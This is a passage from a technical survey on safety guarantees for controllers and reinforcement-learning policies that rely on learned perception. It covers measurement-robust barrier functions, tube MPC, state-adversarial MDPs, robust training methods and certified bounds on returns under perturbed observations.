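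A controller with a wrong position will apply the wrong speed limit. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore require a margin. Suppose the state estimate $\hat x$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and $h$ changes at the rate $a(x) + b(x)u$, where $a$ is the system's own motion and $b$ is the effect of the action. A *measurement-robust control barrier function* is one for which some action always satisfies

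$$a(\hat x) + b(\hat x)u - \varepsilon\,\big(\ell_a + \ell_\alpha + \ell_b\|u\|\big) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

The definition makes this inequality strict for technical reasons. The constants $\ell_a$, $\ell_\alpha$ and $\ell_b$ limit how fast $a$, $\alpha(h)$ and $b$ change with the state. The subtracted term covers the largest error that a wrong estimate could introduce into the condition, so an action that satisfies the condition at the estimate is safe at the true state.

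For the cart, the condition is $u \le 10 - \hat x - \varepsilon$, so an error bound of 0.2 m has the same effect as moving the wall 0.2 m closer. In other systems, the effect of an action depends on the state, so the margin grows with the size of the action. A strong correction may do harm if the estimate is wrong, and a weak one may not be enough, so there may be no action that satisfies the condition.

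The designer can calculate in advance how large a perception error is tolerable in each state. This calculation also shows where to collect data, because the network needs more training images near the states with the least tolerance. At each moment, the controller looks for the permitted action closest to the one that another controller proposes. Unlike a predictive safety filter, it doesn't plan a sequence of actions. The definition of a permitted action doesn't limit its size, so an engineer must check separately that the motors are strong enough.

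The method was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. A learned model, trained on 800 labelled images, estimated the robot's position and tilt from a fixed camera, and the controller assumed an error bound of 0.2. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot left its safe set even though the largest error in that run was 0.183. With the robust version, it stayed inside, but the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not strictly apply.

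If a network's accuracy varies across states, a single error bound for all of them is needlessly loose where the network is accurate. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) instead learn a statistical model that maps each perceived state to an ellipsoid of likely true states. The ellipsoid is larger where perception is less reliable, and the model allows for two true states producing the same perceived state. They then train a neural-network controller together with a barrier function. If training fails because an ellipsoid is too large, the algorithm collects more data for the perceived states that caused the failure. Each ellipsoid contains the true state only with high probability, and they tested the method only in simulation, including a lane-keeping task in CARLA.

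### Planning with a learned sensor

Tube MPC can avoid this circularity by treating the region covered by the training data as another constraint. The planner keeps the whole tube inside that region, where the error bound holds, and the bound ensures that the true state stays inside the tube. Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, combine tube MPC with a neural network whose errors may be biased. They assume both that the error is bounded near an operating point and that the state stays there, whereas the 2019 paper uses the error bound to derive that the state stays there. The assumption is plausible in their experiment, because the training images cover the same 2 × 2 m area where the planner must keep the robot.

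A camera above this area filmed a wheeled robot, and the network was trained on 3,000 images to locate it. The task was fairly easy because a program had already turned each image into a white square on a black background. The robust controller's total cost was about 27% lower than that of a controller designed for Gaussian noise (9,020 against 12,320). The error set reached 4.9 cm to either side of its centre in one direction and 6.7 cm in the other, but Niknejad and colleagues computed it from only 95% of the measured errors. If new errors resemble the measured ones, about one in 20 will fall outside the set. With one control step every 0.35 seconds, that is about once every 7 seconds, so the proof does not cover a run of any significant length.

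*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lets the error bound vary with the state and includes it in the planning problem. A large pretrained vision model turns each image into a list of features, and a small network then reduces these to a few numbers that should depend linearly on the state. To bound the remaining error, the method fits a polynomial that lies above almost all the errors in a calibration set. The planner optimises the route and the feedback together, so it can choose a longer route if the error bound is smaller there.

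The planner deals with the circularity by proposing a tube size and checking it. It finds the largest perception error possible anywhere in the proposed tube, calculates how far errors of that size could push the system, and accepts the tube only if the system would stay inside it. For the cart with $S = 0.5$, a 1.0 m tube fails because errors of up to 0.7 m could push the cart 1.1 m from its plan. A 1.5 m tube passes because errors of up to 0.95 m could push it only 1.35 m. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, so the system may not be able to continue safely afterwards.

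In one simulation, a car had to cross a car park using an overhead camera whose view had an almost opaque patch in the middle. The planned route avoided the patch, whereas a certainty-equivalent controller drove through it.

| Simulated task (750 runs per method) | VISION-SLS | Certainty equivalence | Seeks better views, but has no safety margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
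| Drone, onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |

The table shows how many runs broke a limit. The certainty-equivalent controller did equally well in the drone task, so only the car task shows a safety benefit from taking perception into account when choosing the route. The 1.6% in the car task is about 12 runs, and a valid guarantee would have ruled them out. At least two of the theorem's assumptions did not fully hold in these tests. The polynomial covered the error at only 99% of 500 randomly chosen test states, and increasing the calibration set from 500 to 1,500 points did not improve this. The software also left out the error from approximating the car's nonlinear motion with linear equations.

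Leeman and colleagues also tested the method on a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which used its own camera to cross an office without hitting the furniture. They trained the network on 1,096 images taken under varying light. The error bound was constant and covered 99.8% of the errors along the route. The experiment shows that the method can run on a real robot, but it does not test a bound that grows with distance from the training data. The robot stayed inside its tube in all three runs, which is weak evidence of reliability because a robot that failed one run in three would still complete three in a row about 30% of the time.

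## Is there a best policy when observation errors are chosen by an adversary?

Many learned agents follow a *policy*, a rule that turns each observation into an action, instead of planning a trajectory that a tube could surround. Training adjusts the policy to earn as much reward as possible. A single policy is best wherever the agent starts if its observations are always accurate, but such a policy may not exist if an adversary can alter them, even for an agent that remembers everything it has observed.

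### From the MDP to the SA-MDP

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes an agent that sees the true state. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$ and earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. Under a policy $\pi$, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. The policy's *value* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. If $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

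Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that achieves the highest possible value from every starting state. Because the agent sees which state it is in, it can use the best action for each state separately.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *state-adversarial MDP* (SA-MDP). It adds a set $B(s)$ of states that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The agent chooses its action based on the state it is shown, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. For the cart, $B(x)$ would contain every position within 0.2 m of $x$.

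Against a fixed policy, the strongest adversary reduces the value to the solution of

$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\big].$$

In each state, the adversary shows the observation $\hat s$ that leads to the worst combination of immediate reward and later value. A program can solve the equation by starting with any guess for $\tilde V_\pi$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

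The best attack is easy to compute because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. It sees the true state, its actions are the observations it can show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can compute the best attack in polynomial time even if it can also alter the agent's actions and rewards or the state itself.

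### Two states that look alike

Finding the best policy is harder, as a small example shows. A system has two states and two actions, each numbered 1 and 2. An action earns a reward of 1 if its number matches the state's and 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does, the next state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The adversary can make either state look like the other to the agent.

A *memoryless* policy depends only on the current observation. Let $p$ be the probability that it takes action 1 after seeing "1", and $q$ the probability that it does so after seeing "2". In state 1, the adversary shows whichever observation makes action 1 less likely, so the agent earns $\min(p,q)$ on average. In state 2 it earns $1-\max(p,q)$. The two rewards sum to $1-|p-q|$, so reacting to the observation ($p \neq q$) lowers the total.

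| Policy | Reward per step in state 1 | Reward per step in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the observation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

No memoryless policy is best from both states. Such a policy would need a value of 50.5 from each, or 101 in total. But the total can't exceed 100, because the first step adds at most 1 to it and the later steps add at most 49.5 for each starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that some SA-MDPs have no memoryless policy that is best from every state.

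They also proved that deterministic policies may not be enough. In the example, every deterministic policy does worse than the coin flip from at least one of the two states. The coin helps because the adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose the observation before the coin lands. Flipping a coin helps only with average rewards. If the wrong action drove a cart into a wall, it would cause a crash on half of all steps, so it can't provide the kind of safety guarantee that tubes do.

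The trade-off is small here because the next state is random. It is much larger in a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues. In the first state, action 1 keeps the agent there and earns nothing, while action 2 earns 1 and takes it to the second state. In the second and third states, action 1 keeps the agent there and earns 1, while action 2 earns nothing and takes it to the next state in the cycle. (The paper's appendix lists slightly different transitions, but its values fit this version.) The adversary can make any state look like any other. Always taking action 1 gives a value of 0 from the first state and 100 from the other two, whereas choosing the action by coin flip gives 50 from all three. The policy that is best without an adversary has a value of 100 from every state, which the adversary can reduce to 0.

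These trade-offs arise because the agent must use the same action probabilities in all states that look the same to it. If those states also have the same best action, this doesn't reduce its reward. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) studies "intrinsic" SA-MDPs, in which no permitted perturbation changes the optimal action. The policy that is best without an adversary then earns just as much reward with one. This assumption may be realistic for a car 80 m behind a truck, because the car can drive the same way at 79 m. It fails around any point where the best action changes, such as the distance at which the car has to start braking.

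### Choosing a policy anyway

A designer can instead maximise the worst-case expected value for a given distribution of starting states. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves that a policy achieving this maximum exists if there are finitely many states and actions. The result covers teams in which each agent has its own adversary, with a single agent as a special case.

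If the two-state system starts in state 1 with 90% probability, the best policy is to always take action 1, which has an expected value of 50.4. If the designer knows nothing about the starting state and wants to maximize the lowest value, the coin flip is best.

Such a policy exists but can be hard to find. McMahan and colleagues showed that when an adversary can alter observations, computing the best defence, or even an approximately best one, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do either in polynomial time in every case. The attacker has an easier task because it sees the true state and plans against a fixed policy, while the defender has to prepare for every attack without seeing the state.

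### How much an adversary can cost

A designer who already has a policy can limit the damage by checking how much false observations change its actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

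Here $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The *total variation distance* $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. With only two actions, it is the difference in the probability of either one.

If $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Two values can never differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is useful only if false observations change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. If rewards are never negative, the threshold is about 0.5%.

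How loose the bound is depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. In the two-state example, a policy that follows the observation 55% of the time has a value of 55 without an adversary and 45 with one. The adversary changes the action probabilities by 10 percentage points, so the bound on the loss is 1,980, but the actual loss is 10.

Now suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action and nothing afterwards. It never makes a mistake when its observations are true, but false ones cause a mistake 0.1% of the time. Its value falls from 100 to 90.9, a loss of 9.1, while the bound on the loss is 19.8. The large constant in the bound is partly justified because an agent can lose all its later rewards through a single early mistake.

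Zhang and colleagues used the bound to justify a training penalty on policies whose actions change too much under false observations. But a policy whose actions change little can still perform poorly. The coin flip ignores the observation, so the adversary cannot lower its reward, yet it earns only half of what an agent could earn with accurate observations.

### Uncertain transitions and random errors

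In a *robust MDP*, an older extension of the MDP, an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set, but the agent sees the state that results. This describes errors in the model of the environment, whereas the SA-MDP describes errors in perception. Zhang and colleagues consider robust MDPs more suitable for changes in physical properties such as a robot's mass.

If the adversary chooses the probabilities separately for each state, one memoryless policy can again be best from every state. If its choices are linked across states, the agent may need some memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a model in which the adversary can depart from the normal probabilities only a limited number of times. The best policy then depends on the current state and on a count of these departures, so the agent has to remember one extra number.

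In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the agent can't observe the state directly, but its observation errors are random with known probabilities. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the best policy for a POMDP typically depends on the history. The agent can summarise this history in a belief state, because it knows how likely each observation is in each state. In an SA-MDP, those probabilities depend on the adversary's strategy, which the agent doesn't know.

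| Model | Uncertainty in the two-state example | Best average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Next state is random | 1 |
| Robust MDP | Adversary chooses the chance of each next state | 1 |
| POMDP | Sensor shows the wrong state 20% of the time, at random | 0.8 |
| SA-MDP | Adversary chooses what the agent sees | 0.5 |

Han and colleagues proved that if the adversary's strategy is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary partially observable one. For example, an agent that knows the adversary always swaps the two states can do the opposite of what the observation suggests and earn a reward of 1 per step. An adversary free to change its strategy would then stop swapping them.

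*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies a case between random and adversarial errors. Observations are random, but their probabilities may differ from the designer's model in the worst way within set limits. In one variant, the probabilities can depend on what the agent remembers. In the "sticky" variant, they must stay the same whenever the agent takes the same measurement in the same state. In one example, an agent measures the texture of sand before crossing a corridor. A false "smooth" reading harms the agent at one stage of its policy but helps it at another, so sticky errors do less damage. The sticky variant better describes a miscalibrated sensor, whose errors can't adapt to the agent's plans.

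### What memory adds

Suppose the state in the two-state example alternates at every step and the agent knows that it starts in state 1. A memoryless agent still averages at most 0.5 per step, because the adversary can show both states as "1". An agent that counts its steps always knows the state, whatever the adversary shows, so it earns 1 per step. If it doesn't know the starting state, counting doesn't help until it receives an observation that only one of the states could have produced.

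Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, added this kind of memory to the SA-MDP. Their agent tracks the set $M$ of states it might be in, using the same predict-and-correct steps as set-membership estimation. It then takes the action with the best worst case,

$$a = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M} Q(m,a),$$

where $Q(m,a)$ is the learned value of taking action $a$ in state $m$. The rule is deterministic, so it misses the benefit of randomising. If the two-state system never left its starting state and $M$ stayed at {1, 2}, the agent might take the wrong action forever, while a coin flip would earn 0.5 per step. The learned values may also never settle, because each update can change the policy and with it the adversary's best response.

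*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) measured how much the memory contributes. The agent had to reach gold and avoid bombs on a small map, with position readings that could be off by up to half a step in each direction. At each step, the attacker tried 32 false readings and used the most harmful one. The table shows average scores over ten training runs.

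| Agent | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the reading | 4.08 | −20.75 |
| Assumes the worst among all states near the reading | −0.55 | −26.02 |
| Assumes the worst among states that also fit its history | 3.67 | 1.98 |

Without memory, a cautious policy did no better than one that trusted the reading. An earlier test by Sun and Zheng gave a similar result on a larger map. The worst-case rule alone scored −71, a state estimate from past observations scored 46, and combining the two scored 176. Sun and Zheng ran only ten episodes per method and the scores varied widely, but the combined method was far ahead.

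Memory helps only if it rules out enough of the squares the agent might be in. Venkatesh and colleagues also used a coarser map of 25 squares, on which readings could be off by a whole square. Even with no attacker, the agent with memory scored −687 on average, while an agent that trusted its readings scored 7. The agent with memory still had to consider three or four squares on average, and because some of these were often next to a bomb, it wandered until the time limit in about 70% of episodes.

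An attacker may also exploit what the agent remembers. On the coarse map, the agent with memory averaged −159 against attackers trained to beat it, but −435 when such attackers could see which states it considered possible. An agent that trusted its readings averaged −612 against attackers trained to beat it.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent with memory always has a policy that is best from every starting state. The two-state example with random transitions shows that it doesn't. If the adversary always shows "1", the agent can't tell the two starting states apart, and remembering the past doesn't help it predict the next state. The two values therefore still add up to at most 100.

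Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, settled the question by using the three-state example to show that no single policy is optimal from every starting state. To earn anything from the first state, the agent must at some point try action 2 after a run of observations of that state. The adversary can produce the same run when the true state is the third. Trying action 2 may then take the agent out of the third state, where it was earning 1 per step, so the policy can't also achieve the full value of 100 from that state. But they proved that an optimal policy with memory exists for a given distribution of starting states.

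When the adversary can remember too, either side may benefit. In one small game that Kaplowitz and colleagues analysed, the agent's value falls from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gain memory. The agent first chooses between two actions, either of which can lead to the same state. The most harmful way to misreport that state depends on which action the agent took. An adversary without memory has to compromise between the two cases, which leaves the agent some reward.

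In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, memory helped the agent instead. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary. With one, it was about 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about 60% of the loss. In the original game, the agent could play perfectly by following a fixed sequence of moves and ignoring the screen, so attacking its observations was useless. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to make the starting position uncertain to give the adversary some influence.

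They calculated these values by splitting each step into two, one for the adversary's choice of observation and one for the agent's action. This turns the SA-MDP into a type of game that already had an algorithm, which raises a lower bound on the value and reduces an upper bound until the two nearly meet. On randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiplied the calculation time by 20 to 30, and a ten-step game with four actions took about 37 minutes. Freeway took two seconds because many of its situations are equivalent and could be merged.

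## How much do robust training and certificates protect learned policies?

Exact methods for state-adversarial problems can handle only small games. If the policy is a large neural network, designers can train it to resist false observations, or calculate afterwards how much harm such observations could do. Robust training has made policies much harder to disrupt in tests, but it doesn't guarantee how they will perform. The calculations, called *certificates*, often guarantee only that a single action will stay the same.

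### Penalising changes of action

To keep false observations from changing a policy's actions much, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common training algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The new version, SA-PPO, minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

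The first term is PPO's usual objective. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the action probabilities differ between the true state $s$ and a permitted false observation $\hat s$. The sum covers the states the agent visits during training, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The worst $\hat s$ for a neural network is hard to find. One version of SA-PPO searches for it with randomised steps and may miss it. Another calculates an upper limit on how much the network's output can change, which is safe but may be too high. For example, suppose a small network takes a reading $y$ and outputs the sum of $h_1 = \max(0, y-9)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 10-y)$. For readings between 9.3 and 9.7, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so simple interval arithmetic puts the output between 0.6 and 1.4. The output is actually always 1, because $h_1$ rises exactly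 as $h_2$ falls. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method that also tracks how each part of the network depends on the input.

In 2020, they tested the agents on simulated robots, running each for 50 episodes without an attack and 50 under each of five attacks. They rescaled the state variables to a common range, and an attack could change each variable by at most 0.05 or 0.075, depending on the task. The table shows the average reward without an attack, then under the most harmful of the five.

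| Task | Standard PPO | Ordinary adversarial training | SA-PPO (search version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| Hopper | 3,168 → 733 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |

Ordinary adversarial training, which here attacked the agents during half of their training steps, made them perform worse even when they were not under attack. The attack used in training was also weak, reducing the standard Hopper agent's reward only to 1,799. This was because it presented the agent with observations of bad states, and the action that suits a bad state may be harmless in the true one.

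The penalty doesn't guarantee any level of reward. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss of reward depends on the largest change in action across all states, but training applies the penalty only in states the agent visits and balances it against reward.

### Certifying single actions

The calculation that bounds how much a network's output can change can also provide a certificate. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. If the calculation shows that the same action has the highest estimate for every observation in $B(s)$, no permitted error can change the agent's action in state $s$.

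Zhang and colleagues tried this on Atari games, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Under attack, a standard DQN went from winning every point in Pong to losing every point. The agent trained with the penalty still won every point, and the calculation certified all its actions. The calculation also certified 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. A missing certificate doesn't mean an action is vulnerable. Another Pong agent, trained with the search version of the penalty, also won every point under attack, but the calculation certified none of its actions.

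If every action in an episode has a certificate, attacks can't change the return from that starting point. Otherwise, a program has to check every path that the uncertified actions could lead to. With two possible actions at each of 30 uncertified steps, there are over a billion paths. A different starting point requires new certificates, so even the Pong result covers only the tested episodes.

For a robot with continuous actions, such as motor forces, the calculation gives a bound on how much an action can change. To turn that into a bound on the return, a designer would also need to know how the robot responds to each force. Tube methods start from equations that describe this response, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has no such equations.

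### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

A policy's true worst case is the lowest average return that any permitted adversary can cause. A tested attack is just one such adversary, and a stronger one may exist. Apart from sampling error, this means that

$$\text{certified floor} \;\le\; \text{true worst case} \;\le\; \text{average return under a tested attack}.$$

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) demonstrated this by training a second neural network to choose the false observations. When the policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary MDP, so the adversary can also learn by trial and error. The table compares this learned adversary with the most harmful of five earlier attacks.

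| Task and agent | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, standard PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, standard PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The earlier attacks could make the standard agents stop, but the learned adversary made them run backwards. SA-PPO still helped considerably, although its HalfCheetah agent earned only about half the reward of the standard one without an attack.

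### Training against a learned adversary

The 2021 paper also used the learned adversary as a training partner. Its method, ATLA, alternates between improving the adversary and improving the agent, each against the current version of the other. The best version also gave the agent a memory of past observations and added the SA-PPO penalty. Under the strongest of six kinds of attack, it scored 3,765 on Ant and 4,806 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,511 and 3,028 for SA-PPO. Each score comes from the agent with median robustness among 21 trained with that method, which reduces the influence of lucky training runs.

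The penalty and the adversary address different weaknesses. The penalty discourages a neural network from reacting strongly to tiny changes in its input. But a policy can be fragile even without a network. In a small grid world, the paper calculated the best policy exactly and then let an adversary misreport the agent's position by one square. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap. A policy with memory, designed for that particular adversary, almost eliminated the damage.

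On Ant, memory and adversarial training without the penalty scored 716 under attack, so the penalty was needed there. On Hopper, SA-PPO could not match ATLA even with a stronger penalty, and the strongest penalty reduced the reward to 1,436 when there was no attack. ATLA provides no guarantee either, because the adversary it learns may not be the strongest one.

### Robustness as a constraint

Later methods still use the 2020 penalty. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines it with training on attacked inputs, and selects the final model by its score under attack rather than on accurate observations. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain why adding the penalty to two other robust training methods tends to help. For each method, they derive a bound on the loss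 from an attack, and the bound consists of the method's own objective plus a penalty on changes of action.

They also corrected the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound, which should be $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 20,000 times the largest reward instead of about 19,800. The difference is small, but the original bound can fail. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first mistake and loses 1 at that step and every later one. If false observations cause a mistake with probability 1 in 100,000 at each step, its value falls by 0.1998, which exceeds the original bound of 0.1980 but not the corrected bound of 0.2000.

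Andam and colleagues set a limit on the acceptable loss, such as 20% of the agent's return, instead of fixing the penalty's strength in advance. Training strengthens the penalty when the estimated loss exceeds the limit and relaxes it otherwise. They tested each method on each task against 2,328 attackers from three families, whereas earlier studies used 30 to 216. The table again shows the average return without an attack and under the most harmful one.

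| Task | Penalty with fixed strength | Best of the new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 6,129 → 401 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 → 3,796 | 4,983 → 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 → 1,129 | 2,617 → 1,487 |

The Walker2d result with a fixed penalty is far below the 2,468 that Zhang and colleagues reported with the same task and perturbation limit. Stronger attacks probably explain part of the gap, but the two studies trained different agents. The new results also show that testing against only one type of attack can overstate robustness. Another of the new methods scored 2,667 and 3,108 on Walker2d against two types of attack, but only 1,603 against the third.

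Even 2,328 attackers give only an upper limit, and the 20% setting is not a guarantee. For an agent that could earn the largest reward at every step, the corrected bound would guarantee a loss below 20% only if false observations changed its action probabilities by less than 0.1% on average. To make training practical, Andam and colleagues drop some terms from their bounds and estimate the largest reward from recent data, and they acknowledge that the trained policy may therefore exceed its limit.

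Results are difficult to compare across studies. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which introduces a shared software library for evaluating robustness in reinforcement learning, describes such evaluation as fragmented and inconsistent.

### A floor under the return

*Randomised smoothing* can provide a guarantee for a whole episode. The agent adds random noise to every observation before acting on it. The noise makes true and false observations harder to tell apart, which limits how much an adversary can change the agent's behaviour.

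*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved a guarantee of this kind against adversaries that adapt during the episode. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the agent reaches a given return with probability $p$ when there is no attack. If the squares of all the errors in the episode add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$, the probability under attack is at least

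$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. If $p$ is 99%, the floor is 91% for $\varepsilon = \sigma$, 63% for $\varepsilon = 2\sigma$ and 25% for $\varepsilon = 3\sigma$.

The guarantee doesn't require equations of motion, but it weakens quickly over long episodes. If the cart's sensor reads 0.2 m short for 100 steps, the errors combine to $\varepsilon = \sqrt{100 \times 0.2^2} = 2$ m. With noise of 0.2 m, the guaranteed probability of success is practically zero. Raising it to 91% would require noise of 2 m, and the cart would have to succeed 99% of the time with that much noise in its readings. With known equations of motion, a tube of 0.3 m on either side of the plan covers both the same sensor error and slipping wheels indefinitely.

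*CROP* (2021) provides separate certificates for actions and returns. It certifies an action by averaging the network's value estimates over noisy observations and checking how far the best action leads the second best. For returns, one method adds noise throughout the episode and gives a lower bound on the average return or on a chosen percentile. Another follows every path that could result from changes in the agent's actions. It gives a lower bound on the return itself, but the number of paths can grow quickly.

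A floor under the average return may still allow occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a score that penalises variation:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta \times \text{return}}\big], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

An agent that always earns a reward of 5 scores 5. If $\beta = -0.2$, an agent that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability scores only 2.8, although its average reward is also 5.

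Li and colleagues find a floor for this score by calculating the worst score under any probability distribution over episodes that is close enough to the one without an attack. These distributions include all those the adversary could cause, and probably many it couldn't. The calculation reduces to an optimisation over two numbers, using data from simulated episodes. Because the number of simulations is limited, the floor holds with 99% confidence.

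Their proof follows earlier work in assuming that the adversary disturbs only the first observation. That work includes the policy-smoothing paper, which showed for its own guarantee that an adversary does no worse by using its whole budget at the start.

Li and colleagues tested policies in Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a machine-maintenance problem. Training a policy to avoid risk generally raised its certified floor, especially for larger perturbations, but too much caution lowered it again. A possible reason, illustrated by the maintenance problem, is that a cautious policy repairs the machine while wear is still light, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to delay a necessary repair. A policy that is too cautious spends too much on repairs.

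The guaranteed minimum scores may be of little use at the upper end of the tested range. Li and colleagues used noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ in Lunar Lander and perturbation budgets $\varepsilon$ of up to 1. One version of their method allows the probability of any event to change by up to $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$. This limit is already 68% at a budget of 0.1 and exceeds 99.9999% at 0.5, where the certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest possible score.

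### Is a small ball a realistic set of errors?

Nearly all these methods take $B(s)$ to be a *norm ball*, the set of observations within a fixed distance of the true state. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies policies with some network weights removed, uses the same definition. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* does too, and it gives its agent the ball's radius, or an upper bound on it, during learning. All the attacks in its tests stay inside the ball.

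A ball describes the cart's sensor error well, since the sensor can be off by up to 0.2 m in either direction, but it is a poor description of mud on a camera lens. Mud that covers 1% of the image may turn white pixels black, a change 255 times as large as Zhang and colleagues allowed in their Atari tests. A ball large enough to include such changes would allow them in every pixel, so it would contain every possible image. A policy that must act the same way throughout that ball would have to ignore the camera. A more useful set would allow large changes in a small patch and almost none elsewhere.

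Penalising changes in a policy's actions can make it less safe when perception misses an object. Suppose a car's perception system gives its policy a list of nearby objects that omits a pedestrian. The designer can include this error in $B(s)$, but the car should brake when a pedestrian is there and drive on when the road is clear. Penalising the difference between its actions with and without the pedestrian on the list could teach it to brake less for pedestrians it does see. Without memory, the only safe policy is to brake wherever an undetected pedestrian might be. A car that remembers seeing the pedestrian a second ago can brake for that pedestrian without braking everywhere else one might be.

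Testing against the worst error in a small ball can also overstate the harm from ordinary noise. In the 2020 tests, random errors within the permitted limits barely affected the standard Humanoid agent, which scored 5,271 without them and 5,648 with them. The strongest attack, with errors of the same maximum size, reduced its score to 884. Robustness inside the ball therefore matters most when someone chooses the errors deliberately or a persistent fault happens to push the agent in a harmful direction.

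Even protection against deliberate changes may not extend beyond the attacks used in training and testing. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* cites Korkmaz (2023), who found that robustly trained Atari agents were still vulnerable to image changes not tailored to their policies.

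## Where do error bounds come from when perception and models are learned?

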